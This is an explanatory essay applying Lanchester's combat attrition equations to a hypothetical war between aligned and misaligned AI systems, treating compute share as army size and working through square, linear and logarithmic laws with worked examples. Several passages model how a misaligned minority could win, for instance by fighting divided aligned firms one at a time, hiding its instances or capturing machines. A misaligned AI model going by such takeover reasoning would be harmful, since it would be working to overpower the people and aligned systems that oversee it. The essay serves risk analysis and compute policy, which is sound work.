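# Lanchester's attrition laws and conflict between aligned and misaligned AI systems

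## The question: what a majority of compute would be worth in a fight between AI systems

Lanchester's laws are equations for how two forces wear each other down in a fight. They date from the First World War, and military analysts still build combat simulations on them. Given the size of each force and the rate at which one fighter on each side puts enemies out of action, the equations give the winner and the number of survivors. There are two main versions. Under the square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, so an army twice as large is four times as strong. Under the linear law, it is twice as strong.

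The same equations bear on a possible conflict between aligned and misaligned AI systems. An aligned system pursues what the people responsible for it intend, and a misaligned one pursues other goals against their wishes. If the two kinds come into conflict, does the side with more computing hardware win, and how heavy are its losses? The answer matters for any proposal to reserve most of the world's AI chips for aligned systems, because a small majority might be nearly decisive or worth very little.

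Suppose there are 1,000 instances (running copies of an AI model), of which 600 are aligned and 400 are misaligned. If all of them need the same amount of hardware, the aligned side has a compute share (its fraction of the available AI hardware) of 60 per cent. It outnumbers the misaligned side 3 to 2, which gives it a lead in strength of 9 to 4 under the square law and 3 to 2 under the linear law. Which figure is right, if either is, depends on how the two sides find and hit each other.

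### Why compute can stand in for numbers

A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its hardware will hold. *Train once, deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy takes a few dozen. Doubling the chips about doubles the number of copies a developer can run, so two sides that run the same model in the same way will have copies in proportion to their hardware. This is the only reason to treat a side's share of compute as its share of the combatants.

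Converting chips into an absolute number of workers is much harder. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) uses OpenAI's hardware and usage to estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. If a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, that equals the output of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used far more tokens than this rate implies on software tasks that people also do, and an estimate based on those tasks is between 2.4 million and 24 million people. The paper's central estimate is 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could then perform, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

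That interval is too wide for any forecast that needs the absolute count, but Lanchester's laws predict the winner from ratios. If both sides run the same models, the unknown conversion rate is the same for both and cancels out. It doesn't cancel if one side has better models or gets more work out of each chip.

Speed also complicates the count. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million instances of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. Each side can use its chips to run more instances or faster ones, so a side with 60 per cent of the hardware will not necessarily have 600 out of 1,000 instances.

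Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceX. The two largest users together had about 54 per cent of the five-company total, so on those medians a side with 60 per cent would have needed compute from at least three of the five. All copies of one model share the same internal parameters, so they would probably all be aligned or all be misaligned. The split between the sides would then change by a whole model's share of compute at a time, so the exact 60:40 split in the example is a simplification.

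Epoch AI also distinguishes between who uses compute and who owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent it from cloud companies. A cloud company that can switch off its customers' machines has power over the fight that a count of each side's AI systems leaves out.

### Two origins in the First World War

*Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916) reprinted articles on how aeroplanes would affect war, which Lanchester wrote for the journal *Engineering* between September and December 1914. He was an English engineer and a member of the government's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. He set out the law in a digression, dated 2 October 1914, on why generals try to concentrate their forces.

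His explanation was about weapons. A man with a sword fights one man at a time, so a general who brings twice as many men as the enemy to part of the field still has only about as many striking blows at once. With rifles, many men can fire on a few, and each of the few comes under more fire than he can return. Rifles also made defence indirect. In Lanchester's words, "the enemy is prevented from killing you by your killing him first", so having more riflemen also helps protect a force from losses.

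Lanchester expected readers to object that morale, leadership and luck make such calculations ridiculous. He replied that newspapers and general staffs counted men and guns all the time, and that this was already crude mathematics. He compared accepting the count but refusing the rest to trusting a weighing machine but refusing to correct for arms of unequal length. This is a good reply to people who already count forces, but it doesn't show that squaring the numbers is the right correction in any particular war.

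Major-General Sir David Henderson, who wrote the preface to Lanchester's book, admired the square law but rejected a calculation that compared one aeroplane with one cavalry trooper. He pointed out that an aeroplane needed about twelve officers and men and cost more than twenty horses. People who count AI instances as soldiers face the same problem, because they also have to decide what counts as one unit.

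The equations also have a Russian origin. *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (Osipov, 1915), a series of articles in a military journal, set out the same equations as Lanchester. Almost nothing is known of Osipov, not even his full first name. Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, who translated the articles for the US Army, believe from evidence in the text that he had not seen Lanchester's work. They also point to American forerunners. Bradley Fiske published the essential idea in 1905, and the naval officer Jehu Chase worked out a version in a 1902 staff paper that stayed classified until 1972.

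Osipov began with a list of 38 battles, from Austerlitz in 1805 to Mukden in 1905, whereas Lanchester reasoned from weapons. Osipov left out sieges, strongly entrenched positions and fights against irregular troops. The larger side won 28 of the 38 battles. It lost fewer men than the smaller side in 21 of the 38, more in 14, and the same number in 3. In total, the larger armies fielded 4.65 million men and lost about 603,000 killed and wounded, or 13 per cent. The smaller armies fielded 3.36 million and lost 692,000, or 21 per cent.

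Those totals illustrate two measures that recur in this literature. The force ratio is one side's numbers divided by the other's, here about 1.4 in favour of the larger armies. The casualty exchange ratio is one side's losses divided by the other's over the same period, here about 0.87 for the larger armies. Larger armies did better, but by less than the square law predicts, and Osipov settled on an exponent of 3/2 instead of 2.

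Osipov acknowledged that courage, artillery, terrain and skill all affect casualties in a single battle. But he argued that these factors favour different sides at different times, so over the many battles on his list they tend to cancel out and leave the effect of numbers visible. That argument does not carry over to AI, because there is no comparable list of wars between AI systems, and if the first such war were decisive, there would be no later ones to average it with.

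### Losses as a rate

A rate equation gives the speed at which something is changing, based on the current situation. For a battle, it gives the speed at which each side is losing units. Osipov introduced the idea with arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 riflemen face 800, and each man puts one enemy out of action every 25 units of time. In the first unit of time, the 1,000 lose 32 men and the 800 lose 40. The next starts with 968 against 760, so both losses are slightly smaller.

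After five intervals this gives 856 men against 612. Osipov then cut each interval to a quarter of its length, with a quarter of the hits, and the results hardly changed. As the intervals shrink towards zero, the calculation becomes the rate equation, which gives the exact figures of 859 and 615.

The 4 per cent is the effectiveness of a unit, the rate at which it removes enemy units. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, uses the term "fighting effectiveness" for it and keeps "fighting strength" for the combination of effectiveness and numbers that decides the winner. With A for the number of aligned instances and B for the number of misaligned ones, α is the effectiveness of one aligned instance and β that of one misaligned instance. If both are 0.04, the running example opens like this:

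| Interval | Aligned (A) at start | Misaligned (B) at start | A loses | B loses | Force ratio A/B at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 16 | 24 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 584 | 376 | 15 | 23 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 569 | 353 | 14 | 23 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 555 | 330 | 13 | 22 | 1.68 |

The larger side's lead grows as it fights because the arithmetic assumes that a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are attacking it. This assumption suits aimed fire, in which every attacker can find and engage a chosen target. If attackers have to fire or search blindly over an area, they hit less often as targets become scarce, which gives the smaller side some protection. In that case, two equally effective sides lose the same number of units in each interval, and the linear law holds.

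### What writers on AI risk have assumed about numbers

One well-known argument holds that AI could overpower humanity through numbers, without superhuman intelligence. Training a model takes far more compute than running it. On the estimates in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, the hardware that trained the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn money and rent more machines. If that many AIs with human skills coordinated against people, they would threaten civilisation.

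The argument depends on the AI systems acting together. If some of them stay on the human side, the hundreds of millions are split between two sides, and the argument has no rule for what each side's share is worth.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come closer to the divided case in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligent system or many will shape the future. They suppose that one AI system in ten is aligned. A single dominant system would then have a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, while in a world with many systems, a tenth of them would advocate for humanity. They think a world with many systems is probably safer because people may survive if a "critical mass" of them is aligned, but they warn that humans could become civilian casualties in long wars between AI systems.

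Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not say how large a critical mass is, but an attrition law would help to estimate it. If 100 aligned instances fought 900 opponents, each aligned instance would have to be 9 times as effective as an opponent for the sides to be evenly matched under the linear law, and 81 times as effective under the square law. The aligned side's prospects in a fight to the finish look poor under either law. A minority of one in ten would have to rely mostly on coalitions, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention, in which small states get their way by joining larger ones. But their formal model assumes that bargaining cannot prevent conflict.

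In that model, the number of instances on each side hardly matters. The first powerful system wins if it can prepare an attack before the second has caught up and prepared a defence, and computing power matters only to the extent that it shortens those times. With a long enough head start, 400 instances would beat 600. The model is a serious alternative to any attrition law, which assumes that both sides are fighting from the start.

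### A borrowed law and three places to try it

Nobody appears to have published a fit of either law to conflict between AI systems. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that analysts have applied Lanchester's model to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the war in Ukraine. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) uses the square-law equations to decide who wins imaginary wars between alien civilisations. The equations will give a winner for any two forces, whether or not the forces fight in the way the equations assume.

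The most closely related papers on AI use different mathematics from Lanchester's. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models a struggle between a pro-human movement and one that favours replacing people with AI. Each movement divides its "force strength" among several groups, and in the simplest version a group's chance of winning a battle is proportional to its share of the strength. When the AI-replacement movement is strong, the pro-human movement does best to stay united. This agrees with Lanchester's case for concentrating forces, but the model uses the probability of winning a battle and has no rates of loss.

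Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study what attackers and defenders get for their investment. They expect AI and robotics to multiply both the weapons that states deploy and the software flaws that they can find. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, growth in both sides' investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Under Lanchester's laws, scaling both sides equally doesn't change the winner, so the same side wins at 600 against 400 as at 600,000 against 400,000.

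Without data, the case for using either law depends on whether a fight between AI systems would meet that law's assumptions. Users of the equations have often failed to check this even for ordinary battles, and Perry (2009), in *Fractal Effects in Lanchester Models of Combat*, blames this for part of the equations' poor record against historical data. Lanchester himself was more careful when he studied Trafalgar, breaking the battle into smaller engagements and applying the square law to each.

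AI systems could fight in at least three arenas, and a "loss" means something different in each. In cyber conflict, instances on each side look for flaws in the machines that the other side runs on. A successful attacker may take over a machine and use it, so that 600 machines against 400 becomes 599 against 401. Neither of Lanchester's laws includes this kind of loss, which is known as capture.

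Physical conflict with drones and missiles looks more like the battles Lanchester's laws came from. But AI instances run in data centres, so one missile could destroy thousands of them at once, and the drones they control are a separate population with its own losses.

Lanchester's laws fit economic rivalry least well, because an instance that loses a customer keeps running. The two sides compete for customers, revenue and new chips.

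## The square law: why numbers count twice under aimed fire

Under aimed fire, each side's losses depend only on the number of its enemies and their effectiveness, α for an aligned instance and β for a misaligned one. If dA/dt stands for the speed at which A changes, with a minus sign for a loss, then

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

The square law follows from these two lines.

### From rates of loss to a winner

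Finding the winner doesn't require working out A and B at every moment. MacKay divides one equation by the other, which removes time and leaves

αA dA = βB dB

Here dA and dB are the small losses that the two sides suffer in the same short interval. Adding up the losses since the start (integrating both sides) gives the next line, in which A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers:

α(A₀² − A²) = β(B₀² − B²)

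Rearranging gives

αA² − βB² = αA₀² − βB₀²

The right-hand side contains only starting numbers, so αA² − βB² stays constant as both forces shrink. If this value is positive, A cannot reach zero first, because the value would then be negative. Likewise, B cannot reach zero first if the value is negative. The sign at the start therefore decides the winner, and αA² and βB² are the fighting strengths of the two sides.

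Lanchester proved the same thing with a drawing. It represents two equally effective forces as squares with sides A and B, the sizes of the forces. In each short interval, the larger square loses a long, thin strip and the smaller one loses a shorter, thicker strip of the same area. The difference between the squares' areas therefore stays constant, and when one force is eliminated, it equals the square of the number of survivors in the other.

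In the running example, with equal effectiveness, the difference is 600² − 400², or 200,000. When B reaches zero, A² is 200,000, so A has about 447 instances left and has lost 153 to destroy 400. Most of its losses come early, while B still has many attackers. A loses 110 instances while destroying the first 200 misaligned instances and 43 while destroying the last 200.

B would need to be 2.25 times as effective as A to draw, since 2.25 × 400² equals 600². In an exact draw, both sides shrink together, and in the equations neither ever reaches zero. Lanchester pointed out that this balance is unstable because any advantage one side gains tends to grow. He also warned that a law based on averages does not hold rigidly once only a few units are left.

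### What the extra numbers do

At the start, the average misaligned instance has 1.5 attackers, while the average aligned instance has two-thirds of one, so the misaligned instance runs 2.25 times the risk. A's lead of 3 to 2 counts twice because A has more attackers and B has to spread its attacks over more targets. Johnson and MacKay (2015) explain the law by the same two effects in *Fight the power*, a paper on whether human evolution favoured an instinct for ganging up. They also calculate that if a side outnumbers an equally skilled enemy by 3 to 1 and fights to the finish, each of its members has about a 1 in 18 chance of dying. For an aligned instance in the running example, the chance is about 1 in 4.

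Under the square law, a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit and to the square of the number of units. Lanchester imagined a machine-gunner who does as much damage as 16 riflemen, and asked how many such gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen. The square law gives 250, rather than the 63 or so found by dividing 1,000 by 16. With 250 gunners in place of 1,000 riflemen, each gunner draws the fire that the enemy would have spread over four men, so he lasts a quarter as long and does only four times as much damage as a rifleman before he is hit.

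The square law affects the choice between more instances and faster ones. Suppose the aligned side used its chips to run 200 instances at three times the speed instead of 600 slower ones, and each fast instance was three times as effective. Its strength would be 3 × 200², or 120,000, against 160,000 for the misaligned side, so it would lose a fight that the 600 slower instances would win. If each fast instance were also three times as hard to remove, it would be worth three slow ones, and the aligned side would win. MacKay shows that counting an army in sections of ten men instead of soldiers similarly leaves the winner unchanged, provided that a section both hits ten times as hard as a soldier and takes ten times as long to destroy.

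### Forces that fight one after another

In Lanchester's example, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that it meets in turn, because 40² + 30² = 50². If the two smaller armies combine first, their 70,000 men are nearly twice as strong as the 50,000, by 70² to 50², or 49 to 25. MacKay generalizes this to a force that fights in N equal groups, one after another. If A's 600 instances fight B's 400 this way, each group takes (600/N)² off the square of B's numbers, leaving 400² − 600²/N after N fights. If the result is negative, A has won.

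| Groups (N) | Size of each | 400² − 600²/N | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | −200,000 | A wins with 447 left |
| 2 | 300 | −20,000 | A wins with 141 left |
| 3 | 200 | 40,000 | B wins with 200 left |
| 6 | 100 | 100,000 | B wins with 316 left |
| 600 | 1 | 159,400 | B wins with 399 left |

A side with 60 per cent of the compute loses to a side with 40 per cent if the larger share is split equally among three firms and the enemy can fight them one at a time. The divided side's strength is then the sum of the squares of its firms' sizes. Firms with 300, 200 and 100 instances have a combined strength of 140,000 and also lose to a misaligned side with 400 instances, whose strength is 160,000. Firms with 400, 100 and 100 have 180,000 and win, because the largest firm alone matches the whole misaligned side. A total for "aligned compute" could therefore be badly misleading unless it came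 with an account of who would fight together.

The last two firms could still beat B if they joined forces after the first fell. B would have 346 instances left after destroying the first firm's 200, and the other two firms' combined 400 would beat those and have 200 left. If they waited until the second firm had also fallen, the third would lose. B's plan depends on finishing each fight before the remaining firms notice and respond, which is far more likely if an attack takes hours rather than months. B would also do worse by dividing its own force. If its 400 instances fought in two groups of 200, one after the other, A would win with 529 left instead of 447.

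Simultaneous battles do much less harm to the larger side, since the attacker has to divide too. MacKay notes that if both armies split in half and fight two identical battles at once, the result is the same as for one big battle. But an attacker who knows how the enemy is spread out can do better than an even split. Slavík and Švígler (2026) prove in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* that, to destroy the most enemies, the attacker should send to every battlefield but one either nothing or exactly the number needed to wipe out the force there. This is because, up to that number, each extra attacker adds more to the enemy's losses than the one before.

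If B split its 400 instances evenly against three aligned firms of 200 instances each, it would destroy 153 aligned instances in all. Sending 200 against each of two firms would destroy 400, but it would also use up all of B's instances and leave the third firm untouched.

Lanchester estimated that a fleet divided into two equal parts, each fighting the enemy separately, would need about 40 per cent more ships to match an undivided enemy. He thought the real number was higher, because the enemy might go home for repairs between the two battles, and crews who knew that the odds were hopeless would be demoralised.

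### Nelson's plan for Trafalgar

Lanchester's main historical example was the plan Nelson wrote on 9 October 1805, twelve days before Trafalgar. Nelson expected to have 40 ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. Under the square law, if the fleets had fought in parallel lines, as was customary, the enemy would have won with about 23 ships left (√(46² − 40²)).

Nelson planned instead to cut the enemy's line near the middle. He would send 32 ships against the 23 in the rear half and use his other 8 to delay the 23 in front, which would need a long time to turn back and help. By Lanchester's method, the 32 win with just over 22 ships left, while the enemy's front half beats the 8 and has just under 22 left. The survivors then fight, and the British win with five or six ships left instead of suffering a heavy defeat.

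Lanchester was struck by how well the plan fitted his law. Under the law, cutting a line exactly in half reduces its total strength as far as a single cut can, and 32 ships have almost exactly twice the strength of 23. He concluded that Nelson must have had "some equivalent basis" for his numbers. That seems generous, since any admiral who wanted to concentrate on part of the enemy's line might have drawn up a similar plan. Trafalgar illustrates the law without testing it, because Lanchester's calculations apply to the plan and not the battle. In the battle, 27 British ships in two columns fought 33, and Lanchester himself credited the British with better seamanship and gunnery, which his calculations leave out.

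The Royal Navy took to the idea anyway. Johnson and MacKay quote a letter of June 1916 in which Admiral Jellicoe, commander of the main British fleet, told Lanchester that his law "has become famous in the Grand Fleet".

### Forces made up of different units

Real forces are rarely uniform, and an AI developer might run many cheap instances alongside a few very capable ones. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is the average effectiveness of its units times the square of their total number. Suppose 500 of the 600 aligned instances have an effectiveness of 1 and the other 100 have an effectiveness of 4. The average is 1.5, so the strength is 1.5 × 600², or 540,000.

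Converting the better units into ordinary ones before squaring is a common mistake, because it squares effectiveness along with numbers. The 100 strong instances would count as 400 ordinary ones, which makes 900 in all and a strength of 810,000. MacKay describes military courses that teach this method with tanks, counting 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks worth 30 soldiers each as 1,600 units. Twenty tanks may hit as hard as 600 soldiers, but they give the enemy only 20 targets to spread its fire over. MacKay cites a 1987 article by Thomas Homer-Dixon, *A common misapplication of the Lanchester square law*, on the dispute.

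According to MacKay, John Lepingwell pointed out that Lanchester made a different mistake. Lanchester took the square root of each unit's strength, added up the roots and squared the total. This counts each strong instance as two ordinary ones and gives 700², or 490,000, which is too low. An instance four times as effective is worth only two ordinary ones if its whole force is equally strong, because a smaller force takes more fire per unit. In a mixed force, the ordinary instances draw some of that fire.

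MacKay's rule assumes that the enemy hits each type in proportion to its numbers. If the misaligned side could identify the 100 strong instances and destroy them first, the aligned force's strength would fall from 540,000 to 390,000, not much above the 360,000 of 600 ordinary instances. So a developer with a few very capable instances would have good reason to make them look like the rest. When one side chooses its targets, it can wipe out one type of unit while others are still fighting. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) notes that the fire aimed at that type then has to shift abruptly to the remaining types, which the simpler mixed-force equations don't allow for.

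### The assumptions behind the law

The derivation depends on five assumptions:

- Every unit on both sides is in the fight from the start.
- Every unit can find a target at once.
- A unit that has destroyed its target switches at once to a live one.
- The effectiveness of each side's units stays constant.
- Neither side replaces its losses.

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) describes much the same conditions, in which the forces are exposed to each other, every unit can target the enemy directly, and neither side receives reinforcements.

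A battle in Wyoming in 1867 shows what happens when most of a force can't join the fight. As Johnson and MacKay tell it, Crazy Horse led about 1,000 Sioux warriors against 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians behind a ring of wagons. The warriors attacked up a narrow ravine, where the men in front blocked the shots of those behind, and after several hours they withdrew. The year before, 2,000 Sioux had surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed them all. AI instances that had to attack through one slow network connection would have the same problem as the warriors in the ravine. Other work may also keep instances out of the fight. If 200 of the 600 aligned instances went on serving customers, the other 400 would start evenly matched with the enemy.

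Finding targets matters just as much, because the linear law applies when attackers fire blindly. Lanchester imagined 1,200 riflemen facing 100 machine-gunners. At long range the riflemen lose 16 men for every gunner they hit, so they run out of men first. If they advance until each side can aim at individuals, they win even if half of them die on the way, because 600² is more than 16 × 100².

Attackers can switch targets immediately only if they know when a target is out of action. An attacker that cannot tell a disabled instance from one that has only gone quiet will waste effort on the disabled one, and the larger side has more attackers that can make this mistake. Constant effectiveness is doubtful in any fight over software, since defenders can close a flaw after the first attack that uses it. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* makes constant effectiveness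 an explicit condition for the stronger side to keep its advantage throughout. The assumption that neither side gets replacements also fits AI poorly, because a side with spare chips can start new copies.

These conditions also favor the larger side, so the smaller side has a reason to avoid them. Johnson and MacKay argue that square-law fights are uncommon because the outnumbered side can usually do something to prevent one, such as choosing a narrow pass or fighting back to back. A misaligned side with 400 instances against 600 would have the same reason to avoid an open fight.

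## The linear law and the range of laws around it

An outnumbered side can avoid the square law by fighting in a narrow place or by hiding. In both cases the linear law applies instead, and a force's strength is its numbers times its effectiveness.

### Duels along a line

Lanchester contrasted rifle fire with sword fights, in which extra men wait behind the line until someone in front of them falls. In a sword fight, it makes little difference whether 1,000 men face 1,000 equally skilled opponents all at once or 500 at a time, because each side wins about half the duels either way.

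If F is the number of duels in progress, then

dA/dt = −βF

dB/dt = −αF

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, as it did for the square law. F cancels too, which leaves α dA = β dB and therefore

αA − βB = αA₀ − βB₀

The fighting strengths are therefore αA and βB. F might be fixed, as in a pass with room for ten pairs of men, or it might shrink along with the smaller army. MacKay points out that this makes no difference to the result, as long as the ratio of the two sides' loss rates doesn't depend on their numbers.

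In the running example, with equal effectiveness, A wins under the linear law with 200 instances left. It loses 400 instances to destroy B's 400, compared with 153 under the square law. To draw, B needs to be 1.5 times as effective as A, which means winning three out of five duels. Under the square law, B would need to be 2.25 times as effective.

Dividing a force also does much less harm under the linear law. Three aligned firms with 200 instances each lose under the square law if 400 misaligned instances can fight them one firm at a time. In a series of duels, the first two firms would each lose all their instances but destroy 200 of the enemy's, and the third would never have to fight.

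*Theory of Combat* restates both laws in terms of probability. The linear law holds if each side has a fixed probability of suffering the next casualty, however many units are left. Under the square law, that probability depends on how many units each side has left. If A has 600 units and B has 400, B has a 60 per cent chance of suffering the next loss, and this rises as B shrinks. A side's chance of winning is then the average of its chances after each possible next casualty, weighted by the probability of that casualty.

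If A has 600 units, B has 400 and each duel is even, B has less than one chance in a billion of winning. If A has 6 and B has 4, B wins about 25 per cent of the time under the linear law and 14 per cent under the square law. A lead of 3 to 2 is therefore much safer if the units are hundreds of instances than if they are ten data centres.

### Unaimed fire

The second origin of the linear law is long-range fire at an area. A gun that shells a wood at random hits twice as many tanks if there are twice as many in the wood, so a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

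dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

Here α is the rate at which one A unit removes B units for each B unit in the target area, so it is much smaller than under aimed fire. Dividing the equations again gives α dA = β dB, so αA − βB stays constant and A again has 200 instances left.

Writers sometimes use these equations for duels too, but they don't quite fit. In the equations, doubling both armies quadruples the losses in each interval, but it would at most double the number of duels. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2016) note in *Dispersed combat as mass action with finite search* that experiments on duelling ants led to a version in which the number of duels equals the size of the smaller side.

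Under unaimed fire, spreading out is as good as having more units. In MacKay's version, a unit's effectiveness is inversely proportional to the area the enemy occupies, so B's 400 units could hold A's 600 to a draw by spreading over 1.5 times A's area. If AI instances attacked by probing network addresses at random, the "area" would be the number of addresses where an enemy might be. MacKay warns that dispersal becomes a weakness if the enemy learns to aim, because it can then pick off scattered units before they regroup.

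Hidden forces also take a long time to destroy. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) gives an exact solution in which the losing side approaches zero but never reaches it. Suppose both sides initially lose 20 instances per interval. If they fought duels on a front of fixed width, B would be gone after 20 intervals. Under unaimed fire, A needs 17 intervals to halve B's numbers, 42 to reduce them to 100 and 212 to reduce them to 4. A misaligned side that had clearly lost could still have a few instances running long afterwards.

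### Between blind and aimed fire

Most attackers can see part of the field. Pincombe and colleagues replace the square law's assumption of unlimited detection with a limited range for each soldier. If one aligned instance can watch a share s of the field, and the B misaligned instances are scattered across it at random, the chance that at least one of them is in view is

1 − (1 − s)^B

Only instances with a target in view can attack. The square law holds when targets are so plentiful that nearly every attacker has one. When targets are scarce, the chance of having one is roughly proportional to their number, which gives the linear law. A fight can move from the square law to the linear law as targets are destroyed. For example, if each instance can watch 1 per cent of the field, 98 per cent of A's instances have a target at the start, but only about 10 per cent do once B is down to 10 instances.

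If instances on both sides were equally effective, A would finish that fight with 413 instances, not far below the 447 it would have under the pure square law. If each instance could watch only 0.1 per cent of the field, A would finish with 240.

Pincombe and colleagues conclude that limited detection matters little for large forces in a field of fixed size, since there is nearly always something to shoot at. But if the field grows along with the forces, detection matters however large the forces are. So telling which law applied would require knowing both the number of AI instances on each side and the number of places where they could be running.

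MacKay describes a case in which even aimed fire gives roughly linear results. A few very effective units face a huge number of weak ones. The few find targets everywhere at first, and their rate of kills falls as the targets thin out. The many cannot make their numbers tell, because there are so few enemies to attack. If A is the small, effective side, MacKay's equations become

dA/dt = −βA

dB/dt = −αAB/B₀

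By the time A has lost half its units, B's numbers have fallen to B₀ × exp(−αA₀/2βB₀). The result depends on the ratio of αA₀ to βB₀, the two sides' strengths under the linear law.

Suppose 20 aligned instances, each 400 times as effective as an opponent, face 1,000 misaligned ones. Under the square law, their strength is 160,000 against 1,000,000, so they should lose. In MacKay's equations, only 18 opponents remain when 10 aligned instances are left, and those 10 would easily win an ordinary aimed-fire fight from there. If they were only 100 times as effective, the last 10 would face 368 opponents and go on to lose. MacKay also warns that the small side may win the early stages and still lose the battle. The equations assume that the larger side cannot use its numbers, which is plausible for tanks crowding towards a few defenders but would need a separate argument for software.

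### The logarithmic law

Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's:

dA/dt = −βA

dB/dt = −αB

The logarithmic law is named for the quantity that stays constant, α ln A − β ln B, where ln is the natural logarithm. If both sides are equally effective, forces of 600 and 400 fall to 300 and 200, then to 150 and 100. The ratio stays at 3 to 2, and the equations never produce a winner.

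The more effective side eventually pulls ahead, however badly outnumbered it was at the start, but this can take so long that it hardly matters. If B were 10 per cent more effective than A, B would catch up only when each side had about 7 instances left.

One possible explanation for why a larger enemy would do no more damage is that something other than numbers limits how many enemies can fire, while a larger force exposes more targets. Evidence for this comes from tank fights in north-west Europe during the Second World War, in which one tank met several. Peterson (1967), in *On the "Logarithmic Law" of Attrition and its Application to Tank Combat*, reports that the first kill in these fights seemed to follow the logarithmic law, while the second came closer to the square law.

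When one tank fights five of equal quality, the chance that the five lose a tank first is 5 in 6 under the logarithmic law, 1 in 2 under the linear law and 1 in 6 under the square law. A group of five is easier to spot than a single tank, which would help the single tank fire first. Once it has fired, the others know where it is and can all aim at it. This would explain the change after the first kill, but there were too few later kills for Peterson to follow the pattern further.

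The letter also cites H. K. Weiss, who found that losses in the largest battles of the American Civil War tended to follow the logarithmic law. Tanks and massed infantry have little in common, so the two cases may have different causes.

Losses not caused by enemy fire can follow the same pattern. Sickness removes soldiers roughly in proportion to how many there are, and *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (Panchev and Vitanov, 2008) includes a term of this kind in its equations. Routine hardware failures would have the same effect on AI systems, since a side with more machines has more that can break.

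### Bracken's general form

Bracken, who was studying the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, proposed a pair of equations that includes all three laws. A side's loss rate is a constant times its own numbers to the power q and the enemy's numbers to the power p:

dA/dt = −β A^q B^p

dB/dt = −α A^p B^q

Dividing the first by the second and collecting each side's numbers gives

α A^(p−q) dA = β B^(p−q) dB

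Adding up the losses raises each power by one, so the quantity that stays constant is

α A^(1+p−q) − β B^(1+p−q)

The power 1 + p − q is the size exponent, which measures how much numbers count in fighting strength. It is 2 for the square law, where p is 1 and q is 0, and 1 for unaimed fire, where p and q are both 1. (MacKay's note misprints the exponent for unaimed fire as 0.) For the logarithmic law, p is 0 and q is 1, so the exponent is 0. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so fighting strength depends only on effectiveness. The formula for the constant quantity breaks down in this case, and the logarithms replace it.

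Values in between are also possible. Osipov's exponent of 3/2, for example, means that p exceeds q by a half. Only the difference between p and q affects who wins, so very different kinds of fighting can produce the same winner. Panchev and Vitanov work through a case with p equal to 2 and q equal to 1, which has the same winner and the same number of survivors as the square law, although the loser's numbers approach zero without reaching it.

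Joshua Epstein's more general equations allow the powers to differ between the two sides, but he argued that they should all lie between 0 and 1. In Bracken's form, that would keep the size exponent between 0 and 2. Panchev and Vitanov see no evidence for such a limit. An exponent above 2 would make sense if attackers made each other more effective, for example by sharing information about the enemy's defences. If p were 2 and q were 0, the exponent would be 3, and a 3 to 2 lead in numbers would give a 27 to 8 lead in strength.

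Bracken's form is based on data instead of on clear assumptions about how the sides fight, which MacKay calls "always a dangerous path". Analysts have found such varied values of p and q in different battles that MacKay thinks this type of model is of little use for predicting any particular battle.

### Telling the laws apart by their losses

The casualty exchange ratio offers a practical test. In Bracken's form, the number of A units lost for each B unit lost is, at any moment,

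(β/α) × (A/B)^(q−p)

The test is to see how this number changes as the force ratio A/B changes. With equal effectiveness, the laws predict the following:

| Law | A's loss rate | p | q | Size exponent | A lost per B lost, at 3 to 2 | A lost per B lost, at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | βB | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Linear (duels on a fixed front) | β × constant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
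| Linear (unaimed fire) | βAB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | βA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

Doubling the force ratio halves the exchange ratio under the square law, doesn't change it under the linear law, and doubles it under the logarithmic law. On a graph of exchange ratio against force ratio with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points should fall on a straight line, and the size exponent is 1 minus the line's slope.

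If the larger and smaller armies in Osipov's data were equally effective on average, the force ratio and exchange ratio from his totals imply a size exponent of roughly 1.4, close to the 3/2 he chose.

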